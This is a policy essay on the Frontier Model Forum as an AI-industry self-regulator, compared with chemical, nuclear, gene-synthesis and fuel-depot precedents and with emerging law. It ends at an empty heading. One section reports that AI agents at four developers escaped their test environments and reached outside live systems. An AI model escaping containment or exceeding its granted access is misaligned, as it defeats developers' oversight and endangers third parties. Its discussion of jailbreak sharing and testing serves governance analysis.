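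In its June 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum suggested a weaker commitment on competition than two of its members, OpenAI and Anthropic, had already made. The Forum mentioned that developers could commit to safety standards "as stringent as the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic had both promised to remain *more* protective than a less careful rival. The information-sharing suggestion may have gone further than some members' policies, but the Forum said developers could share the information privately.

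Other documents are harder to judge. The Forum's report on capability assessments rarely identifies which members follow which practices, so a recommendation to test low-refusal models could require new work from one firm and none from another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices*, from 2024, drew on information that members had already published and on discussions with their experts, so its recommendations were unlikely to surprise them. The jailbreak scale also had a predecessor at a member firm, Anthropic, which had published its own draft scale by early July 2026, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026).

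Outsiders can't use the documents as evidence that the Forum is willing to place significant burdens on the companies that fund it. The recommendations could still be right, because good guidance would require no changes from members whose policies were already excellent.

### The information-sharing agreement

The agreement that the member firms signed in March 2025 depends much less on outsiders' trust. It is voluntary and covers three categories of information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, defines them as follows:

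- vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or corrupted training data;
- threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including information about who might be responsible;
- capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

The information goes to the companies that signed. The Forum also planned to try sharing it with outsiders, starting with other frontier AI companies, and to set up channels to governments and others "as needed". Regulators do not automatically receive it. In a May 2026 brief, the Forum distinguishes this kind of voluntary exchange from incident reporting, in which a developer formally notifies a government body of a qualifying incident.

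According to the progress update, members shared information on security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, which helped them make their models safer. Meserole (2026) told Congress in June that the Forum had established the sharing mechanism. The update contains no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many jailbreaks members exchanged or whether one company supplied nearly all of them.

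The channel could still be very useful. If Google sends Microsoft a new jailbreak, Microsoft can test it on its own model the same afternoon, so it doesn't need to trust Google's motives. An official reading a brief on biological risk usually can't test its claims and has to rely on the people who wrote it. A sharing channel therefore needs credibility mainly among its users, while a norm needs it among outsiders.

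Members still have reasons to withhold information. A company that reports a jailbreak may get useful warnings in return, but one that reports a dangerous new capability also shows its competitors how advanced its model is. The agreement is voluntary, so each firm decides what to report.

The channel has also begun to influence the Forum's norms. The Forum used it to develop documents on emerging practice and test data for dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Real examples should make this guidance more accurate, but if they remain confidential, outsiders can't check whether the Forum drew the right conclusions from them.

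### The case for starting with description

The Forum has good reason to describe practices before it sets strict rules. Developers can't compare their results if they use the same word for different tests, so it helps to distinguish a bottleneck assessment from a threat simulation. Even a plain list of options can help a company write its first framework. The Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), for instance, sorts the safeguards that can reduce biological misuse.

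A precise rule can also go out of date quickly. If the Forum had set a pass mark on a biology benchmark in 2025, it might soon have had to replace that mark, because benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once the best ones score close to 100%. Developers might also have trained their models to do well on that test.

A description can also reveal differences that a vague common rule would hide, such as the members' different baselines for biological risk. A brief containing only the consensus sentence would have looked more authoritative but given critics much less information.

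This defence is strongest if the early documents lead to more precise ones. The jailbreak scale is a promising example, because the Forum has turned a loose idea of severity into scores that it can test and revise. Progress on biology has been slower. In May 2025 the Forum suggested that it might be useful to agree on what counts as "significant" help for a novice. By the end of July 2026, it had published briefs on biological safeguards, multilingual testing and AI agents that use biological tools, but none devoted to defining that word.

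## What happens when a member departs from the norms

Even a precise norm does little if nobody checks whether companies follow it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page describes its mandates, board and fees, but does not mention audits of members, reports on their compliance or penalties. The Forum asks applicants for evidence about their safety work but mentions no later check.

All six companies that have joined the Forum still belong to it, so it has never expelled a member. There is no public record of a milder penalty, such as a warning or suspension, though the Forum's unpublished bylaws might allow one. Most of its documents only describe options, so they would be hard to enforce. But the Forum could easily check whether members' public reports on biological tests contain the items that its brief recommends, and publish the results.

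### Why a member might free-ride

When one company causes a disaster, the public often blames the whole industry. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) explains that because companies share the damage from such failures, each is tempted to free ride by leaving the expensive work of preventing them to the others.

Suppose each of six members can buy a safeguard for $60 million. Each safeguard makes a disaster less likely, which is worth $20 million to every member because they share a reputation.

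| One member's gain or loss | The other five buy the safeguard | The other five don't |
|---|---|---|
| It buys the safeguard | Gains $60 million | Loses $40 million |
| It doesn't | Gains $100 million | $0 |

A member is $40 million better off if it doesn't buy the safeguard, whatever the others do. If all six members reason this way, nobody buys it, even though each would have gained $60 million if everyone had. An inspector who caught half the free riders could change this, but only if the penalty were more than $80 million. Neither inspections nor penalties would deter free riding without the other.

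Some companies would pay anyway. If a safeguard were worth $70 million to the largest member, that member would buy it even if the other five did nothing. King and Lenox make this argument in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* about chemical companies such as DuPont, which have so much at stake in the industry's reputation that they may accept some free riding by others.

Companies can also free-ride from outside. Nash, who studied the environmental codes of US trade associations, notes that non-members get many of the benefits of an association's work, including its lobbying. A free rider inside the association does more damage because it can use its membership as cover. After an accident, it can tell a court that it followed the industry's accepted practice. A shared code makes careful and careless companies look alike, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen."

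### The chemical industry's experiment

The best evidence on whether members free-ride comes from the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the US chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and in polls, most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

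The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets. The pollution code called for continuing reductions without specifying how large they should be, so a company could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so for breaking the codes.

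This could still have worked. Executives might shame a laggard at an industry meeting, managers might come to care more about the environment, and companies might learn from one another how to cut pollution more cheaply. King and Lenox tested whether these informal pressures were enough.

They used the reports on toxic emissions that US factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions each year with what they would expect that year from a facility of the same size and type.

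Companies with relatively high emissions were more likely to belong to the programme. After it began, members also improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation in companies' yearly improvement, but statistically significant. When King and Lenox instead looked at how individual companies changed after joining or leaving, the estimated effect of membership was still negative but no longer significant. Few companies joined or left during the period, so this second test had little data. It is safest to conclude only that members showed no sign of improving faster, not that the programme made them worse.

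The industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. In one model, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to non-members. They also warn that members might have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, and that the models explain little of the variation between companies.

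### More pollution, but fewer accidents

A simple comparison of members with non-members can mislead if the companies that join are different to begin with. The programme will look worse than it is if companies with old, dirty plants join to get help, and better than it is if companies already planning to clean up join for the publicity.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this problem with instrumental variables, which here are factors that affect whether a company joins but don't directly affect a plant's pollution. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make Dow more willing to join Responsible Care, but it wouldn't directly change the pollution from a Dow plant in Louisiana. If pressure in New Jersey predicts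 more pollution in Louisiana, membership is the likely reason. The method fails if Dow also uses what it learns in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant.

The published study covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. On average, belonging to Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership cancelled out almost four years of progress. The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The earlier version, which had a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, found increases of 7% to 9% in only some of its models. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

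The same two economists found almost the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) used instrumental variables to estimate that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69.3% reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even so, they valued the losses avoided at $180 million a year.

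One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. Companies may therefore follow a voluntary norm much more readily when it also protects them. If so, the Forum's members would have good reason to follow its advice on preventing model theft, but less reason to follow burdensome advice on guarding against biological weapons, whose victims would mostly be outsiders.

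### What outside certification changed

The American Chemistry Council eventually accepted that self-assessment wasn't enough. It added a voluntary peer review in 1996 and announced compulsory outside certification in 2002, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Certification started in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007. Accredited auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its facilities, and the company must renew its certificate every three years.

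*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

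This may be because the auditors check whether a company has a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but don't set a limit on its emissions. Certification may also have come too late to add much, because by 2002 government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988. It's also possible that certification had an effect too small to detect.

An AI audit could fail in the same way if the auditor certified that a developer has a frontier framework, a safety team and a schedule of tests, but never asked whether the developer's latest model can help someone make a virus.

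In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programmes tend to have impartial checks and a group outside the industry, such as a government or campaign group, that can put pressure on members. The nuclear industry has both.

### How the nuclear industry polices itself

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, US nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the country has belonged to it since.

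INPO isn't independent of the companies it inspects. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), member companies elected its board, then made up of 12 chief executives and two company presidents, and paid most of its $81.6 million budget through dues. The board also had an advisory council of 9 to 15 people, mostly from outside the industry. The Forum promised a similar council in 2023.

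INPO differs from the Forum most in how it treats its members. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described INPO's inspections while looking for a model for the oil industry. About 20 people inspected each nuclear site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other nuclear companies who joined only for that inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the plant, and up to two more weeks writing and reviewing their report.

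The company receives the report and a numerical score, and INPO then checks whether the company has fixed the problems. If it hasn't, INPO's chief executive can raise the matter with the company's chief executive and then with its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company. By 2007 it had never needed to, but a suspension would have made insurance harder to get. The industry's mutual insurer also reads INPO's evaluations for anything that might affect whether it can insure a plant.

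The evaluations are otherwise confidential. When INPO shares a lesson from one plant with the rest of the industry, it removes the plant's name. Managers may be more willing to admit mistakes under these rules, but people who live near a plant can't read what the inspectors found.

When INPO cannot get a plant to improve, the public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can still act. INPO notifies the NRC of serious problems at particular plants. King and Lenox write that INPO had twice chosen to share its own assessment of a plant with the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) with INPO leaves legal responsibility for licensing and regulating plants with the government. In 1991 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations instead of its own inspections. Claims Journal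 (2010) reported that Bill Reilly, co-chairman of the Deepwater Horizon commission, wanted any oil industry body modelled on INPO to supplement strong federal regulation.

By INPO's own figures, plants became much safer after the early 1980s, but nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. In the early 1980s a typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year, and by 2007 most had none. Workers' radiation doses and industrial accident rates fell to about a seventh of their 1980s levels. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the regulator was inspecting the same plants throughout.

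### Which of these features the Forum has

| Feature | INPO | The Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Teams visit every site every two years | None announced |
| Ratings | A numerical score after each evaluation | None announced |
| Pressure on chief executives | Chief executives sit on the board, and INPO can take a problem to a company's own board | Mostly policy and public affairs staff sit on the board, and there is no published procedure for raising a problem |
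| Insurance | The industry's insurer reads the evaluations | No published link |
| Confidentiality | Companies receive private evaluations | Members share information about threats and flaws privately |
| Public regulator | Licenses plants and can shut them down | No US federal agency licenses frontier models |
| Advocacy | Does not promote nuclear power to legislators | Says it does not lobby |

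Like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the Forum offers confidentiality and has a similar rule against lobbying, but it lacks the features that create consequences for INPO members who ignore advice. Confidentiality encourages nuclear companies to be frank with INPO's inspectors, who will return to check on them. The Forum's members can also share problems in confidence, but no inspectors look for problems they leave out.

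The Forum could copy some of this without new laws. For example, staff from Google and Microsoft could inspect Anthropic's testing and give their report to its chief executive. Such inspections would be harder than in the nuclear industry, where regulation limited competition between companies, because an engineer from a rival AI developer could learn a great deal in two weeks.

Public pressure on AI developers is also weaker. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Anthropic decided not to give Britain's AI Security Institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model for testing before release. Developers had usually allowed such tests, but the tests are voluntary, whereas a nuclear company can't turn its regulator away.

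### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its frontier framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

This didn't break the Forum's admission rules. Applicants need safety reviews that can delay or suspend a model's *deployment*, while Anthropic's pledge concerned *development*, which includes training a model it may never release. A company could refuse ever to pause training and still meet the criterion, as long as its reviewers could delay or suspend the finished model's release.

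Such reviews can stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model didn't meet the company's safety standards. But OpenAI made that decision itself, and the Forum's criterion would have allowed the release.

There is a reasonable case for Anthropic's change. If one careful developer stops while the others continue, it may lose its influence over the technology without making anyone safer. A trade association should be able to help with this problem, because a company loses less by pausing if its rivals have agreed to pause too. The Forum's June 2025 report on risk thresholds discussed this competitive pressure but didn't set a joint rule on when to stop.

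Seven months later, in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to improve their models more slowly and to agree on common safety standards. He also asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that they could do this. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He worried that the largest developers would use them to protect their position.

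Antitrust law would also make it harder for the Forum to discipline members. King and Lenox note that it often limits how far companies can penalise one another for breaking a collective agreement, and a regulator might see expelling a rival as an attempt to harm that company. That is one reason to leave enforcement to a separate body, such as the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

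### Agents that escaped their tests

By the end of September 2026, four of the Forum's six members had confirmed containment failures, in which an AI system gets out of the environment where its developer is testing it. According to Fladgate, agents at Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI got out, and in some cases reached other organisations' live systems.

The Forum's 2026 guidance on agents covered limiting and monitoring their actions, but left the choice of measures largely to developers. An auditor could not have used it to show that the four companies had broken a Forum norm. A stricter norm might have required, for example, that an agent being tested for hacking skills have no route to the internet, and that someone outside the testing team confirm this before the test.

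The information-sharing agreement might have helped more. Its definition of a threat doesn't fit a case where the model is the intruder, but the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* page lists autonomy as an example of a worrying capability, so a company could have reported an escape under that heading. Outsiders can't tell whether the first company affected warned the others, but a warning would have let them check their own test environments the same week.

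The jailbreak scale the Forum opened for comment that autumn deals with a different problem, because an agent can leave its test environment without anyone trying to jailbreak it.

OpenAI and Anthropic looked for a solution outside the Forum and began negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's models for vulnerabilities. The testing would resemble INPO's peer inspections, and a court could enforce the agreement, unlike the Forum's guidance. However, the agreement would cover only models already on the market, which each company would test through the same kind of connection that customers use. It wouldn't let either company's engineers inspect the environments where the other tests its unreleased agents.

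The Forum could still collect the details of these failures from all four companies and publish the lessons without naming the companies, as INPO does for problems at nuclear plants. The companies have already admitted the failures, so they would have less to hide than usual.

### Do members do better than non-members?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asks independent experts to grade developers on safety. In the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D. Among the non-members, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai received a D and Alibaba a D-.

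The three highest grades went to Forum members, but eight companies are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the index didn't cover Amazon or Microsoft. Meta had been a member for a year and a half but scored no better than most of the non-members.

Selection is a bigger problem, because the Forum admits companies that publish safety guidelines and support outside research, and the experts reward much the same things. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google might therefore have earned the same grades if the Forum had never existed. In the chemical industry, by contrast, dirtier companies were more likely to join. The grades also came out before the containment failures of 2026, so they don't show whether members control their agents better than non-members.

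## Whether regulators, courts and outside experts accept the Forum's norms

The Forum has announced no penalty for members that ignore its guidance. A regulator or court could impose one, but it would first have to accept the guidance as a measure of what developers ought to do. Such acceptance would also establish a Forum norm as good practice, and it usually leaves public evidence.

### Citation, reliance and endorsement

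Suppose a government agency publishes a guide to testing AI models for biological risk. It could use a Forum brief in several ways:

- It cites the brief if it mentions it in a footnote, perhaps only as an example of what companies do.
- It relies on the brief if it takes something from it, such as the definition of a novice, that it would otherwise have had to work out for itself.
- It endorses the brief if it tells developers that following the brief is enough.

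A Forum brief counts as good practice only if regulators, courts or outside experts endorse it. A citation is not enough, because someone might cite the brief to criticize it, and an agency can borrow a definition from a document it considers too lenient.

Counting citations can also understate the Forum's influence. An official might pick up an idea at a Forum workshop and never credit the Forum, or hear the same idea from Microsoft and credit Microsoft.

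### The US government's guidelines on misuse

The US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, provides an early test. In July 2024 it published draft guidelines on how developers should keep people from misusing their models. The Frontier Model Forum (2024) praised the institute for the draft in comments that September. The institute then revised the guidelines using feedback from, according to NIST, more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society.

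The new draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) has 111 endnotes. None cites the Forum, but several cite its members' work, including OpenAI's reports on GPT-4 and o1, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google's research on finding software vulnerabilities. The institute evidently valued the companies' knowledge but got it directly from them.

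It also cited the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that technology companies helped found but that includes civil society groups. For advice on transparency, it pointed to three texts that governments had helped negotiate or write: the voluntary commitments companies made to the White House in 2023, those they made to governments at the Seoul summit in 2024, and the G7's code of conduct for developers.

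The lack of a citation is weak evidence against the Forum, because the draft came out in January 2025 and the Forum didn't start publishing technical reports until that April. But the Forum had already published briefs on red teaming, evaluations and security, which the institute could have cited.

The draft does share an idea the Forum favours. It covers only marginal risk, the danger a model adds, which the Forum also stressed in its later comments to NIST. But the institute credited the idea to another government agency and a group of academic researchers, so officials and the Forum may agree because they have read the same papers.

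The government's draft guidelines were hardly stricter than the Forum's briefs. They were voluntary, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute offered its practices as examples that developers could apply "in a manner they deem appropriate". It also warned that the best ways to measure misuse were still changing. A critic who finds the Forum's briefs too permissive should therefore find this draft too permissive as well. Unlike the Forum, however, the institute did not depend on AI developers for its budget.

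### State and European law

A legislature can give an industry norm legal force without endorsing any particular document. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and comply with a frontier framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The act doesn't define "industry-consensus best practices" or name the Forum.

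The act requires a description but doesn't mandate any particular practice, so a developer could answer this question by citing the Forum's briefs or by explaining that it considered them and preferred its own methods.

The duty to comply with the published framework can make a Forum recommendation binding on a developer that promises to follow it. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to always use at least two types of evaluation to judge whether a model helps novices make biological weapons, as the Forum recommends. If it then releases a model after running a single benchmark, it has broken its own framework, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A more cautious developer would write that it "takes account of" the Forum's publications, which would give the attorney general almost nothing to enforce.

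New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable, and they might well have looked at industry practice. The amended act largely follows California's approach instead, and it doesn't name the Forum either.

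The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". The EU's code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, likewise calls for "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations in its safety and security chapter. The code does not appear to name the Forum.

"State of the art" is a higher standard than "industry-consensus best practices". The code uses the first term for the forefront of research and technology, which may be well ahead of what most companies have agreed to do. A developer could cite the Forum's report on capability assessments to show that its methods are normal. But the Forum calls that report a snapshot of current practices, so it is poor evidence that those methods are at the forefront. If a university laboratory had since found a much better test, the European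 Commission's AI Office could reasonably ask why the developer wasn't using it.

The code also shows how a norm that no regulator wrote can gain official acceptance. Independent experts led the drafting, and about 1,000 participants, including AI companies, could comment. The Commission and the EU's member states then assessed the code and found it adequate. Of the Forum's six members, only Meta publicly refused to sign. No Forum brief has been through a comparable assessment.

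A proposed US federal law would go further than California's. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Frontier developers would have to hire independent auditors licensed by CAISI. The auditors would check whether a company followed its own framework and whether its precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate. If the precautions were inadequate, the auditors would explain what the company should do differently.

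An auditor with that job would need something to compare the company with, and the Forum's reports would be an obvious place to start, though the auditor would have to judge whether the practices in them were good enough. The draft didn't force companies to follow the auditors' advice, but an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would. The draft's most controversial part would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. House Democrats, reluctant to give Republicans a win before the midterm elections, signalled they would oppose it, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too.

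### When a whole industry is careless

American courts have long used industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, but they don't have to accept it as sufficient. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932.

In March 1928, two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing barges of coal up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank a barge from each tow. A naval radio station had broadcast warnings of bad weather. Other tugs in the area heard them and took shelter, but neither the *Hooper* nor the *Montrose* had a working radio. Only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with receivers, and the others left crews to bring their own.

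Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that courts must decide in the end what the law requires. A reliable radio was cheap and would have saved the barges, so the court held the tugs' owner liable.

The case is less radical than its reputation suggests. As Hand pointed out, the tug companies had no settled custom of going without radios. Some crews had them and some didn't, so the court didn't have to overrule a practice that the whole industry had carefully considered and agreed on. Courts also defer more to custom in some professions, and in medical malpractice cases many American courts still let doctors' customary practice set the standard.

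Hand later suggested a test that does not rely on custom. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), he wrote that a defendant is negligent for failing to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. If a developer could spend $5 million to isolate its test environments from the internet, and this would reduce the chance of a $10 billion accident by one in a thousand, the precaution would prevent an expected $10 million of harm. Under this test, failing to take it would be negligent even if no other developer had taken it. But the probability is hard to estimate. A court can look at past voyages to judge the risk to a tug in a gale, but no one has comparable records for AI agents that break out of their tests or for novices who try to make a virus.

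That uncertainty should make the Forum's documents more influential in court. A judge who can't estimate the probability will want to know what competent developers do, and could look to a brief that six of them have approved. The developer could cite the brief in its defence, but a victim could also cite it against a member that had ignored its own trade association's advice. Members may therefore have a reason to keep the advice vague.

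The industry has been reluctant to predict how courts will assign blame. Michael Sellitto, who has represented Anthropic on the Forum's board, spoke at a cybersecurity conference in Singapore in October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*, he said that responsibility for a cyberattack involving an AI system would depend on the facts, such as whether someone had deployed the system as intended. He thought choosing a single liability rule in advance would be very difficult because people can use the models for almost anything.

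### How gene-synthesis companies won official support

Two other industries wrote safety norms that regulators came to support. In one of them, companies make DNA to order.

Customers can email a DNA synthesis company a genetic sequence and receive the physical DNA by post. Most are ordinary researchers, but one could order part of a dangerous virus. In 2006 a *Guardian* journalist showed that this was a practical problem by buying a short fragment of smallpox DNA. The same year, an advisory board to the US government recommended that companies screen their orders.

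Gene synthesis companies at first disagreed about how thoroughly to screen orders. One group wanted human experts to examine any suspicious match. Two large suppliers proposed a cheaper system that would have a computer compare orders with a fixed list. Critics objected that this would lead companies to compete by lowering their standards, and when five large companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, they kept the human review. Their protocol also required members to check who their customers were and keep records for eight years.

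The US Department of Health and Human Services, which was already working on its own guidance, published a draft for public comment at about the same time as the consortium's protocol and issued the final version in 2010. Under the guidance, companies were to screen both the sequence and the customer, as the consortium's members had already agreed to do. The government therefore endorsed the practice but wrote its own text instead of adopting the industry's.

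Stronger support came 14 years later, in 2024, when the White House issued a framework under which federally funded researchers were to buy DNA only from suppliers that screened their orders. The U.S. AI Safety Institute cites this framework, but no Forum document, in its guidelines on AI misuse. In May 2025, however, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

Outsiders could also test whether the screening worked. With the FBI's approval, Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them sent the DNA. So the government had supported a practice that was sensible in principle but many companies carried out badly. It would be fairly easy to test AI developers in a similar way, by trying a known jailbreak on every Forum member's model and counting how many models still answered.

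### The Buncefield fire

The other example is the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, where petrol overflowed from a storage tank early on December 11, 2005. The tank's gauge had stuck, and a separate switch that should have stopped the flow didn't work. The petrol formed a huge cloud of vapour that exploded, injuring 43 people and starting a fire that burned for days.

The authorities set up an independent board to investigate, and in 2007 it published 25 recommendations on the design and operation of fuel depots. Meanwhile, regulators and fuel companies had formed a joint group to turn the lessons into detailed standards. A successor group, which also included trade unions, finished the work in 2009. In its guidance, the group called for large petrol tanks to have an automatic system, independent of the normal gauge, to prevent overfilling.

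HSE had taken part from the beginning and published the guidance itself. Its inspectors could use the guidance when they visited a depot, and a company that installed weaker protection would have had to convince an inspector that its tanks were just as safe. Courts were already enforcing the law. In 2010, they ordered five companies to pay a total of £9.5 million in fines and costs over the disaster.

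The fuel industry had contributed plenty of expertise, and its companies had to pay for the new equipment. But the guidance was credible because people outside the industry had established what went wrong, and a regulator with the power to close a depot had agreed to the remedy.

| | Gene synthesis | Buncefield | The Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted the norm | A threat that researchers and a journalist had publicised | An explosion | Concern about severe risks from future models |
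| Who wrote it | Companies, while the government prepared its own guidance | Companies, regulators and later unions | The Forum and its member firms, with invited experts |
| Who judged it | Officials, after public comment | The regulator, as a co-author | No public authority, so far as published records show |
| What an outsider can test | Whether a supplier sends dangerous DNA | Whether a depot has the equipment | Mostly whether a developer followed a process |

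Neither history shows that a disaster is necessary. The US government acted on DNA screening before anyone had used mail-order DNA in an attack. But in both industries, officials worked on the problem themselves and had their own reasons to think the remedy was sensible, rather than just accepting an association's word that its members agreed.

If the Forum wanted similar treatment, it could ask CAISI or Britain's AI Security Institute to help write a norm on isolating test environments. The containment failures of 2026 gave governments and companies a reason to act, and a government expert could check whether an environment was cut off from the internet. Checking this would be much easier than agreeing on how much help with biology a model should be allowed to give.

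### The critics, from 2023 to 2026

Critics questioned the Forum's independence as soon as it launched. In July 2023 Andrew Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey's Institute for People-Centred AI, told the *Guardian* that governments had let the private sector take the lead on AI. He wanted independent oversight that represented the people the technology would affect. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, saw the companies' assurances as an attempt to avoid regulation and argued that rules had to come from governments. The Forum's guidance didn't exist yet, so both critics were objecting to who would write it.

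Three years later, on September 21, 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement making a related argument, after AI systems had got around testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) listed signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported that the count had risen to 21 countries by the next day.

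The leaders asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before release and evaluations by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They asked members of the United Nations to explore a new international institution that could set standards and help verify that countries and companies met them.

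The Straits Times described the statement as a call for binding government control "to replace corporate self-regulation". This goes beyond the text, which mentions neither self-regulation nor the Forum and gives companies the job of developing safety protocols. The Forum could help them do that, but its report on third-party assessments lets developers decide whether to use outside testers. The report would have to be considerably stricter to meet the leaders' first demand.

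The statement was also weaker than the headlines made it sound. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that it was not binding, set no technical thresholds and created no new agency. The United States and China, where most leading developers are based, had not signed, nor had Britain or France.

Some campaigners thought the leaders had chosen the wrong remedy. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, warned that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on as before. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he wanted the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and to make developers liable for damage. He believed the threat of prison for executives, or fines in the billions, would quickly end the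 companies' irresponsible behaviour. On this view, better industry norms are unnecessary, because severe enough penalties will make companies work out for themselves how to be careful.

Others accepted a role for private standards but wanted outsiders to check them. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, called for minimum standards for testing AI, similar to those in accounting, and for certified independent auditors. A private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting rules for American companies, but the Securities and Exchange Commission officially recognises its standards. Since 2002, federal law has also required public companies to fund the Board, so they can't stop paying because they dislike a new rule, as a member of the Forum eventually could.

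That September, Bill Gates also said that self-regulation was not enough for AI, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

### What the Forum and its defenders reply

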